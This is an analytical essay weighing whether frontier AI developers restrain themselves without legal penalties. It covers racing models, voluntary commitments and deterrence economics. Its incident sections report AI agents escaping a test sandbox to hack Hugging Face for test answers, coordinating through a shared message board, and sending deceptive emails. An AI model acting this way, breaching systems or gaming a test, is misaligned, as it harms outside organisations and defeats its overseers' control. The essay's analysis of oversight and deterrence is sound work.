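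The payoffs are invented, but they show how the strength of a deterrent depends on the danger. To make holding back the better choice whatever the rival does, the expected penalty for building has to exceed 8 units when the chance of disaster is 10%, and 4 units when it is 50%. At 95%, no penalty is necessary. The penalty therefore has to be largest when developers see little danger to themselves. In the middle range, a law could also work by assuring each developer that the other will hold back, which might take a much smaller penalty.

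Grace also describes a case in which caution is best at a much lower risk. Unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. A player who puts everything into safety has no chance of finishing first, but this is still the best choice in her model because half the benefit of the player's safety work carries over to the rival's AI. But this player cares how the future turns out, whoever wins. A company that cares only about profit gains much less from making its rival's victory safer.

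Grace argues that coordination can be as simple as everyone understanding the danger, just as almost nobody eats sand even though no treaty forbids it. She also lists valuable technologies, such as human cloning and geoengineering, that people have developed slowly or hardly at all because of concerns about safety or ethics. In some of her examples, people held back without a law, as when early researchers in genetic engineering organised their own moratorium on certain experiments. But other examples depended on legal force. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, and the person who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

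In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (April 2026) argues that AI companies' racing doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Cities might compete to drag the biggest wooden horse through their gates without knowing whether it holds treasure or enemy soldiers. She also wrote in TIME that the AI itself may win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that winning may not let anyone dominate the losers, so the prize may be smaller than the racers think.

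This is a good reply to a developer who says that competition leaves it no choice, but it is a weaker objection to premise 4. If developers are racing against their own interests, self-interest isn't restraining them now and would do so only if they understood those interests better. Better information or a law might change that.

The argument also depends on whose interests are at stake. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives a general formula for two equally matched players. An agreement to pause can hold without enforcement if each side can verify that the other is complying and the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. According to the post, Amodei and Elon Musk have both given probabilities of 10% or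 more.

The formula gives a very different answer for a company that counts only its own money. Suppose winning would be worth ten times its present business, and disaster would cost it only that business. The chance of disaster would then have to exceed 91% before self-interest held the company back. The people in charge could also lose their lives, which may matter more to them than the share price. But a comment under the post points out that a leader who expects AI to defeat ageing has a personal reason to hurry.

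### The conditions for restraint

Self-interest can substitute for a law only if developers judge the danger correctly, see and respond to each other's progress, and lose enough themselves when something goes wrong.

The first condition matters because people act on the danger they perceive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities in almost every economically relevant field. If both states believe a loss of control would be harmful enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they expect less harm, they may race, especially when neither is far ahead. In some cases, the leading state pauses out of fear, and a less worried rival races to overtake it.

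A mistake about the hazard could do great harm in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Suppose the true hazard in the earlier example is 8% a year, but both firms believe it is 4%, perhaps out of honest overconfidence. They will race, with a 55% chance of disaster within ten years, even though pacing would have made both richer. One mistaken firm may be enough to cause this, since the other can't keep the industry below the threshold alone.

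Seeing a rival's progress helps only if each firm's restraint affects what the other does. This largely explains why *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a different conclusion from Fudenberg and Koh, even though a disaster hits every player in both models. In *Strategic Preemption*, the race is already under way, each player assumes the other will accelerate, and the loser gets almost nothing, so neither gains by waiting. Even a serious but survivable AI disaster doesn't slow the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other, so if one holds back, its rival may too. Real developers can also change course, but they can respond only to what they can see of their rivals' behavior.

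As for the third condition, any disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model ends firms' profits forever, so those firms have far more to lose than a real developer would in most disasters. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. Legal liability is one way to make firms count those losses, and insurers may reinforce it, so this point supports having a law.

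Firms have much less reason to restrain themselves if a catastrophe would leave the industry in business. Suppose each disaster in the earlier example permanently cut both firms' profits by a tenth instead of eliminating them. Joint pacing would then be more profitable than joint racing only if racing caused more than one disaster every two years.

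## What developers have done under voluntary commitments

Self-interest, customers and reputation can replace a law only if they still restrain developers when caution hurts their business. Frontier developers have made many voluntary commitments since 2023, and events in 2026 made several of them damaging to keep. The companies' responses are the best available test of premise 4, that only law can close the gap.

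### What would count for and against the claim

Developers have operated under voluntary commitments long enough for either side to find supporting examples, so this section first sets out what would count as evidence. The claim that well-funded developers will build unsafe AI without legal deterrents gains support if a developer weakens a burdensome promise, or refuses a precaution its own staff request, and cites a rival or a launch date as the reason. It loses support if a developer voluntarily gives up something valuable for safety and keeps doing so while its rivals continue development.

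Some evidence about how developers behave without legal deterrents is weaker than it looks. Keeping a promise that requires little sacrifice doesn't show that a company would keep a more demanding one. Restrictions that officials impose are not self-restraint. An accident alone doesn't prove recklessness, because careful organisations have accidents too, but it is stronger evidence if someone had warned the company beforehand. Some of the caution companies showed in 2026 may have been an effect of law, because California's act was in force and companies could see that more legislation might follow.

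### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, the White House secured eight commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, the companies promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, report publicly on safety and guard their model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run a model. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

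In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 cases and agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest.

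The average score was 53%, which is a poor guide to frontier developers because the signatories included companies such as Adobe and Salesforce. The four signatories that Epoch AI counts at the frontier all scored higher, with OpenAI at 83%, Anthropic at 80%, Google at 77% and Meta at 67%. Elon Musk's xAI did not sign.

The scores on individual indicators are more informative than the totals. All 16 companies published what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. On protecting model weights, 11 companies scored zero, including Meta, and none got full marks. (Wang and colleagues give the average for this commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but only 17% fits the scores they report for individual companies.) The point for empowering trust and safety teams required evidence that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Google and Inflection were the only companies to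 get it, while OpenAI, the top scorer overall, did not.

This is roughly what the narrower form of premise 2 predicts, since the companies did best on work that customers can see and reward. But a score of zero may only mean that a company disclosed nothing, and companies have good reasons to keep security work private. The study also can't show how much of this work the companies would have done without the commitments.

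At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, OpenAI and other companies also agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to OpenAI, these call on companies to develop and deploy frontier models safely, share information about how they reduce risks, and publish safety frameworks. It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework, but each company writes its own, which is also a weakness of the frameworks California now requires.

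### Promises under pressure

In 2023, OpenAI promised to test its models. According to a 2024 report in the Sun Journal, some members of the company's safety team felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol so that GPT-4o could launch in May 2024. Before the testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party. In the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*, company spokeswoman Lindsey Held said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful, and that it had initially held back some features to continue its safety work. A member of the team that ran the tests said the company was rethinking its approach because this was "not the best way to do it".

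By April 2025, OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing from months to days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Better tools can make testing faster without making it worse, but OpenAI had promised rigorous testing and was alone in deciding how much was enough.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a commitment in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

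This meets the test set out above, because Anthropic dropped a burdensome promise and gave its rivals' conduct as the reason. That reason may be a good one. One lab's restraint lowered the risk in Gan's model, but all the labs in that model take equal care. If the most careful lab stops, a less careful one may take its place at the front. Even so, Anthropic kept the promise only as long as it thought that wise, and such a promise can't reassure a rival deciding whether to slow down too.

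### Models that broke into real systems

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that the agents hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test.

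Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes how two models that OpenAI was testing, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research system, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the answers to the test. The models reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw, then used stolen credentials and further flaws to enter Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI took several more days to connect the activity to its own tests.

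OpenAI said that the breach involved no model planned for upcoming release, and that it had since deactivated and encrypted the research system. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers later traced the behaviour to early May, when agents struggling with their tasks had begun to leave notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a kind of message board where the agents shared partial exploits and divided the work.

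Other developers disclosed similar events, with different explanations:

- **Anthropic** reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems. By its account the models did not escape, because the test set-up had given them internet access by mistake. In its own assessment that September, Anthropic nevertheless called the behaviour misaligned, since the models had discounted signs that the systems were real.
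- **Meta's** Muse Spark 1.1 broke into an unnamed company's systems and made unauthorised changes. Irregular, the outside firm whose misconfiguration had let the model reach the internet, said this was the same kind of error as in Anthropic's tests and not an escape.
- **Google** also disclosed that a model had left its test environment and attacked outside systems.

None of these incidents, as reported, came near the scale of harm in California's definition of catastrophe, but they are evidence about how carefully developers handle models that could do worse. In the OpenAI incident, the victim noticed the attack before OpenAI understood that it was responsible.

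Competition may not be the whole explanation. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with no product to launch, had similar trouble when it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in July. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but its researchers still don't fully understand why the models acted against real targets. Evidently, people under no competitive pressure can also misjudge these models, and fining developers would not by itself provide the understanding that the researchers lacked.

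The number of incidents is also a poor basis for ranking the companies, because a developer that looks harder and publishes more will appear worse than one that does neither. The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026), for example, covers six more cases that OpenAI disclosed in September under a new framework for reporting misalignment.

### The warnings at OpenAI

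A New York Times investigation of September 29, 2026, reprinted in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), fits the claim most closely. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two employees emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. According to the employees, OpenAI added no security protocols.

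Outside researchers also said that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports of security flaws. Some of the flaws exposed employees' internal messages, and others would have let the researchers see OpenAI's code and users' chat logs.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, includes OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the company is committed to safety, takes every report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and acts at once when outside researchers report a flaw to it. He also acknowledged that it needs to improve faster, and said that it had slowed some of its AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs the AI Futures Project, blamed the company for poor controls and careless training, but said that its competitors were not much better.

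The account relies on two employees who spoke without authorisation and on emails the reporters saw. The emails show that executives put a release date ahead of a precaution, but not how dangerous they thought this was. They may have judged an escape very unlikely. Even then, they had less reason to check that judgement than if OpenAI would have had to pay for all the harm an escape caused.

A second insider gave a similar account a few days later. According to 新京报's *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), a Chinese news report, David Robinson had worked at OpenAI for more than three years, helped draft its safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model releases. He wrote in The Atlantic that the company hurried from one launch to the next without reaching the level of caution he thought necessary. A researcher leaving Anthropic made a broader accusation, that competition for the lead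 was overriding safety at Anthropic and its rivals. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, but Robinson was unusually well placed to see how OpenAI applied its framework.

### Restraint that cost something

The same companies have also held models back, though several of the best-known cases were not voluntary. Nolan reports that the US government restricted some models in the summer of 2026.

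| Decision in 2026 | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a safer version of Mythos, its most capable model for hacking | The company |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks | The company, to comply with export controls |
| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 and splits it into restricted tiers | The company, after officials raised concerns |
| OpenAI shuts down the research system behind the Hugging Face attack | The company |
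| OpenAI slows work on its next model, Astra | The company, under its own framework |
| OpenAI delays its sale of shares to the public | The company |

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model is the best evidence against the claim that well-funded developers will build unsafe AI without legal deterrents. On August 7, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards, and it did so. It also paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. Axios noted that this might be the first time a frontier developer had committed to slowing development of one of its models over such concerns. Anthropic did not do the same, and said a week later that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a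 186-page report.

OpenAI kept an expensive promise while its main rival carried on, which counts against the claim that developers won't do this without law. Two details weaken the example. California's law obliges large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so OpenAI may not have been entirely free to ignore its own, though the maximum penalty is too small to have mattered much to a company of its size. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework. The company explained that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. That is a fair reason to revise it, but OpenAI started the revision just as the framework began to constrain it.

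The slowdown was also temporary. OpenAI said from the start that it would eventually release Astra, and by November it had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against superhuman AI, as arguing that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause". Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive. She thought the pause could be a guide for handling later safety concerns, since what matters is that developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to.

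OpenAI's delayed share offering is harder to interpret. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wanted to wait until it could "make confident safety decisions". Staying private may well protect such decisions from impatient shareholders. But OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time, so the delay didn't leave it short of money to compete.

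Some of the pressure to slow down probably came from staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its safety teams had all recently left. Sceptics of regulation point to this kind of restraint, because a developer depends on a few people who can easily find work elsewhere. But the pressure weakens once people leave, because those who care most about safety tend to go first, and fewer people remain in the company to support the next request for more testing.

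Both companies have also let outsiders examine their models. Of the 16 companies in the study of the 2023 commitments, only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the US government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute direct access to their models. The British tests produced findings that embarrassed both companies. The firms Fudenberg and Koh describe need to see into rivals' unreleased models to keep pacing. Outside assessment could let them do so, but only if the assessors are free to report what they find and a developer can't end the arrangement when the findings are bad.

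### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

In late July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

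The signers wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Their main concern was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. The signers acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

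Senior staff at four competing developers said that a slowdown might become necessary and that their own companies could not manage one alone. Their statements support the claim and match premise 4 almost exactly, and they come from people who know the pressure at first hand. Many of them had something to lose by saying so, since investors don't usually like to hear it. According to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings.

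But the statement is also evidence against the view that developers take every risk they can get away with, because it shows that many of the people who build frontier AI want caution and would welcome a rule that bound everyone. It also gives each company an excuse not to act alone, and companies have an interest in having one. OpenAI slowed Astra on its own about ten days later, so the claim that "no lab can slow alone" was too strong, at least for a short delay to one model.

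The signers wanted a way to verify that a slowdown was happening everywhere at once, and they did not ask for penalties. If developers are in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm will pace if it expects the other to, verification might achieve much of the slowdown with only modest sanctions. If some developers would race regardless, verification would only reveal that they were racing.

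### The White House Accord

The federal government responded with another set of voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

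Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control and audit that companies should establish if they train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
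2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord leaves open whether these measures will later become law, but it imposes no regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves.

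Its defenders disagree about how much it achieves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". But Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* also quotes him as saying at the meeting that with cooperation "we can win safely". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended.

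The best argument for the accord is that it addresses the failure at OpenAI fairly directly. Under the second and fourth layers, a warning about poor monitoring should reach an independent board committee instead of stopping with executives responsible for a launch. A director who ignored the warning would leave a record that could matter to shareholders, journalists or a court.

Critics object that the accord has no penalty. Basu summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Gan's analysis noted that it also sets no limit on speed. A less obvious weakness is that auditors check whether controls are "operating as intended", the wording quoted in The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Each company decides what it intends, so a developer with weak controls would pass if those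 controls worked as designed.

Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to the companies that make them, and publicly verifiable. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 promises because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models. It does less well on verification because none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so outsiders may struggle to tell whether a company complies.

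In August 2026, leading developers accepted another voluntary framework with the administration, under which they may give the government a model for up to 30 days before release. The administration does not plan to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable federal rules, objected that a rulebook known only to the companies "doesn't work". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute criticized it from the opposite side, as in effect an arbitrary licensing regime.

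### Which version of the claim the record supports

There is good evidence that developers take more risk under voluntary commitments than they would under an effective legal deterrent. OpenAI's executives cited a release schedule as their reason for continuing tests that employees had called poorly monitored. Anthropic cited its rivals' conduct as its reason for dropping its commitment to pause. "Pacing the Frontier" describes the same pressure in general terms. How much more risk developers take is unknown because there is no comparison group of similar developers under strict law.

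The developers' own statements suggest that at least one of them has crossed the limit of what the public would accept, though this is less certain because the incidents don't show the absolute risk of a grave disaster. Anthropic warned in its draft prospectus for investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Amodei has put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. That estimate covers the whole industry. Split evenly among five frontier developers, it would still be about 2% each, which is 20 times the 1 in 1,000 used as the public's limit in the first section's invented example. Such estimates are guesses, and the public might accept a higher risk in return for large benefits, but a 20-fold gap leaves a lot of room for error.

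The evidence is too narrow to show that most developers build unsafe AI. Nearly all the detail concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclose a lot and employ people who talk to journalists. Much less is known about xAI, and the evidence on Google and Meta comes mainly from single incidents.

Premise 4 is too strong. Pressure from staff, alarm after a serious breach, and the company's own framework led OpenAI to slow down without a large legal penalty, so other forces can provide some restraint. But the clearest restraint at OpenAI came after its models had broken into other companies, and it lasted a few months at most. A useful deterrent would have to change the earlier decision, when executives had received employees' warnings and chose to keep to the release date.

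## How large a penalty must be to deter

Whether a legal penalty would have changed that decision depends on what OpenAI's executives expected to gain by keeping to the release date, and on how likely and severe they thought the punishment would be. Economists have a simple rule for combining these quantities, which shows that a fine large enough to deter one kind of violation can be thousands of times too small to deter another.

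### The deterrence condition

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as an ordinary economic choice. On this view, people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose.

Suppose a violation brings a gain G. The detection probability p is the chance that the authorities discover the violation, prove it and impose a penalty S. The violator keeps the gain either way, so it can expect to end up with

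(1 − p)·G + p·(G − S) = G − p·S.

An actor who cares only about this average will obey if it is negative, which happens when the penalty S is larger than G/p. Under this deterrence condition, the penalty must be more than twice the gain if violators face a 50% chance of punishment, and more than ten times the gain if they face a 10% chance.

If a court also confiscates the gain, the confiscated amount counts towards S. Confiscation alone isn't enough unless punishment is certain, because a violator who sometimes escapes punishment and otherwise loses only the gain still profits on average.

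The detection probability, p, is easy to overestimate because it combines several steps. If the authorities have an 80% chance of discovering a violation, an 80% chance of then proving it and an 80% chance of then imposing the penalty, p is only 51%. Deterrence depends on the developer's own estimate of p. The public learned of the ignored warnings at OpenAI because employees talked to reporters. Executives who expect their staff to keep quiet may estimate p at close to zero.

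How well a penalty deters also depends on offenders' attitudes to risk. According to Becker, offenders who like risk respond more to a higher chance of punishment than to an equal percentage increase in the penalty, while the reverse is true of offenders who dislike it. Studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, including robbery and burglary, usually found that the chance of punishment had the larger effect, but they are weak evidence of how the boards of AI companies would respond.

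Detecting violations costs the government money, whereas a fine only transfers it. Becker showed that if deterrence depends only on the probability of being caught times the size of the penalty (p·S), the cheapest policy is to catch very few violators and impose very large fines on them. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) points out that nobody can pay more than they own, and recommends adding prison only once the fine has reached that limit.

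A higher penalty can lower the chance of punishment, since juries may become less willing to convict and violators may try harder to hide. If doubling a fine from $2 billion to $4 billion reduced the chance of punishment from 50% to 20%, the expected fine would fall from $1 billion to $800 million. For frontier AI, more concealment would do further damage, because other developers and the government learn about dangerous model behaviour largely from what companies disclose.

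### A skipped test and a month's lead

Under the deterrence condition, the penalty needed to stop a frontier developer from skipping a $200,000 safety test is very different from the penalty needed to stop it from releasing a model a month earlier than the law allows.

The value of a month's lead depends on how much the company is worth. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking private investment in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, and that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Suppose a month's lead is worth 0.1% of a developer's value, an assumption that nobody outside the companies can check. The lead would then be worth $1.4 billion to a developer valued at $1.4 trillion.

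| Chance of punishment | Penalty needed to deter skipping the test | Penalty needed to deter taking the month | Yearly turnover at which a 3% fine would deter taking the month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200,000 | $1.4 billion | $47 billion |
| 50% | $400,000 | $2.8 billion | $93 billion |
| 10% | $2 million | $14 billion | $467 billion |
| 1% | $20 million | $140 billion | $4.7 trillion |

*The penalty or turnover must exceed the amount shown.*

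A $1 million fine, California's maximum for a single violation, deters a developer from skipping the test only if the chance of punishment is above 20%. When the gain is the month's lead, a 50% chance of punishment requires a penalty of $2.8 billion, or 2,800 times that maximum. Better enforcement can't make up the difference, because even if the $1 million fine were certain, it would cost the developer only about as much as a half-hour delay.

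This conclusion holds even if the assumed value of a month's lead is far too high. If a month's lead were worth a hundredth as much, or $14 million, the penalty would still have to exceed $28 million at a 50% chance of punishment. The assumed value may also be too low. In Gan's model of three racing labs, a month's delay reduces each lab's value by about 2.75%, though that figure depends on Gan's assumption about how hard the labs race.

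A modest fine with a fair chance of enforcement may be enough to secure disclosure when disclosure costs a frontier developer little, as with publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident that outsiders already know about. It may not be enough when an embarrassing incident has gone unnoticed, since revealing it could cost the developer far more than a $1 million fine. The same fine would have almost no effect on a developer's decision whether to hold back a finished model while a rival releases one.

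Fines that scale with the size of the company come closer to being large enough. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for providers of general-purpose models. A developer with a hypothetical turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. That would deter it from taking the month's lead only if the chance of punishment were above 93%. If the chance were 50%, the developer's turnover would have to exceed $93 billion for the maximum fine to deter it.

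Turnover is a poor basis for setting penalties in this industry, because investors value frontier developers mainly for what they may earn years from now. A small improvement in a developer's prospects can therefore be worth a large share of its current turnover. A fine set at a percentage of turnover that would be a serious loss for a supermarket chain may be affordable for an AI developer that expects its turnover to grow tenfold.

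The law doesn't have to supply the whole deterrent, though. If a developer expects to lose customers, staff or investors because of a violation, that expected loss offsets part of the gain. If the expected loss is $1.2 billion, only $200 million of the gain from the month's lead remains, and at a 50% chance of punishment a penalty above $400 million would be enough. People who think reputation restrains developers therefore have a good reason to favour smaller penalties than the table suggests. But a $1 million cap would be sufficient only if reputational losses offset nearly all of the gain.

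A penalty of $2.8 billion would be 0.2% of the developer's assumed value, and a company able to raise $30 billion from private investors could probably pay it. Companies reach the limit of what they can pay when a court tries to charge them for a catastrophe, which can cost far more than they could earn from any single decision to hurry.

### Matching the penalty to the harm or to the gain

The table sets the penalty according to the developer's gain. Polinsky and Shavell usually recommend setting it according to the harm, again divided by the chance of punishment. If the harm is h and the chance of punishment is p, the penalty is h/p and the developer expects to pay h on average, so it goes ahead only when its gain is larger than the harm. This makes the developer take everyone's losses into account but leaves the decision to it, whereas a penalty based on the gain is meant to stop the act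 altogether.

In the first section's invented example, a developer saves $200 million by skipping a measure that would have prevented an expected harm of $1 billion. At a 50% chance of punishment, a penalty based on the gain has to exceed $400 million to deter the developer. One based on the harm would be $2 billion, which would also deter it.

A penalty based on the injurer's gain can fail to deter if the court underestimates that gain even slightly. *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1993) gives an example in which an injurer gains $1,000 from a harmful act, but the court estimates the gain at $950. The injurer keeps $50 after paying the penalty, so they go ahead whether the harm is $2,000 or $200,000. If the penalty is based on the harm, the court has to underestimate by much more before a very harmful act becomes profitable.

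They simulated a million people, each of whom could gain between $1 and $100 from an act that caused between $1 and $100 of harm. When the court's estimates of the gain and the harm were each wrong by at most $1, and people knew the errors in advance, penalties based on the gain left social welfare 32% below the ideal, while penalties based on the harm left it less than 1% below. When the maximum error about the harm was raised to $25, these losses became 35% and 4%.

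The risk of underestimating a developer's gain is a strong argument against trying to match it exactly. If a regulator sets a fine of $1.3 billion for a month's lead that is worth $1.4 billion, the developer comes out $100 million ahead by breaking the law, even if punishment is certain. Setting the fine above the estimated gain provides a margin of safety. The US racketeering statute, for example, allows a fine of up to twice the offender's gross profits, though even the maximum deters a calculating offender only when the chance of punishment is above 50%.

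But estimates of catastrophic AI risk can be wrong by much more than the errors in Polinsky and Shavell's calculation. Suppose the regulator thinks the skipped measure would have lowered the chance of disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, when the true figure is one point. The regulator then estimates the expected harm at $100 million and, given a 50% chance of punishment, sets the penalty at $200 million. The developer expects to pay $100 million but saves $200 million by skipping the measure, so a penalty based on the harm fails to deter it. A tenfold mistake about a small probability is easy to make. The cost of a safety measure is often easier to establish, since it appears in the company's accounts.

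Under the theory, an act is acceptable if its gain exceeds its harm, because the offender's gain counts as a benefit to society. In a race, however, much of the gain from a month's lead is a loss to rivals. Suppose a month's lead is worth $1.4 billion to the developer, and the expected harm to the public from gaining it is $1 billion. A penalty based on that harm would not deter the developer, though society may gain nothing to offset the danger. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that some writers would not count offenders' gains at all, and that leaving them out would justify heavier penalties and more enforcement. Those writers have the better case when a decision mainly shifts a prize from one developer to another.

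A regulator could estimate both quantities and use the larger one. That would protect against underestimating either, but it would sometimes stop a worthwhile release.

### Evidence from other industries

The deterrence condition assumes that companies weigh penalties against gains, and research on corporate crime only partly supports it. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, 2016), a meta-analysis, statistically pools 80 estimates of deterrent effects from 58 studies. It sorts the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy (such as inspecting companies) and combinations of these.

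When governments used a single type of measure, only regulatory policy had a statistically significant deterrent effect on companies, and this effect varied with the type of study. Combinations of measures consistently deterred offending. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), an earlier review by some of the same researchers, searched for studies up to the summer of 2012. It found that laws had a small deterrent effect on companies, but there was too little evidence to judge their effect on individuals.

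The success of combinations fits the deterrence condition, in which the penalty is multiplied by the chance of punishment, so inspections and fines each do little without the other. The pooled results don't prove that this is why combinations work. They also don't show that punishment alone fails, because they don't compare each penalty with what the company stood to gain. If many of the fines were too small to meet the condition, Becker would have predicted weak effects. Even so, a regulator for frontier AI could reasonably conclude that it needs inspectors as well as fines.

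### When a fine works as a price

A small fine can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, per child when parents were at least ten minutes late, and withdrew it twelve weeks later. The other four centres charged no fine.

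| Average late arrivals per centre each week | Before the fine | While the fine applied | After its withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals by parents doubled while the fine was in force and did not fall when it ended. The fine was small compared with the 15 to 20 shekels an hour that a babysitter in Israel earned. Its size explains why it deterred few parents, but not why more of them came late than before it was introduced.

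Gneezy and Rustichini think parents inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst that could happen if they came late. The contract had not specified a penalty, so parents might previously have feared something serious, such as the centre refusing to keep their child. Once they had learned otherwise, withdrawing the fine did not restore their earlier caution.

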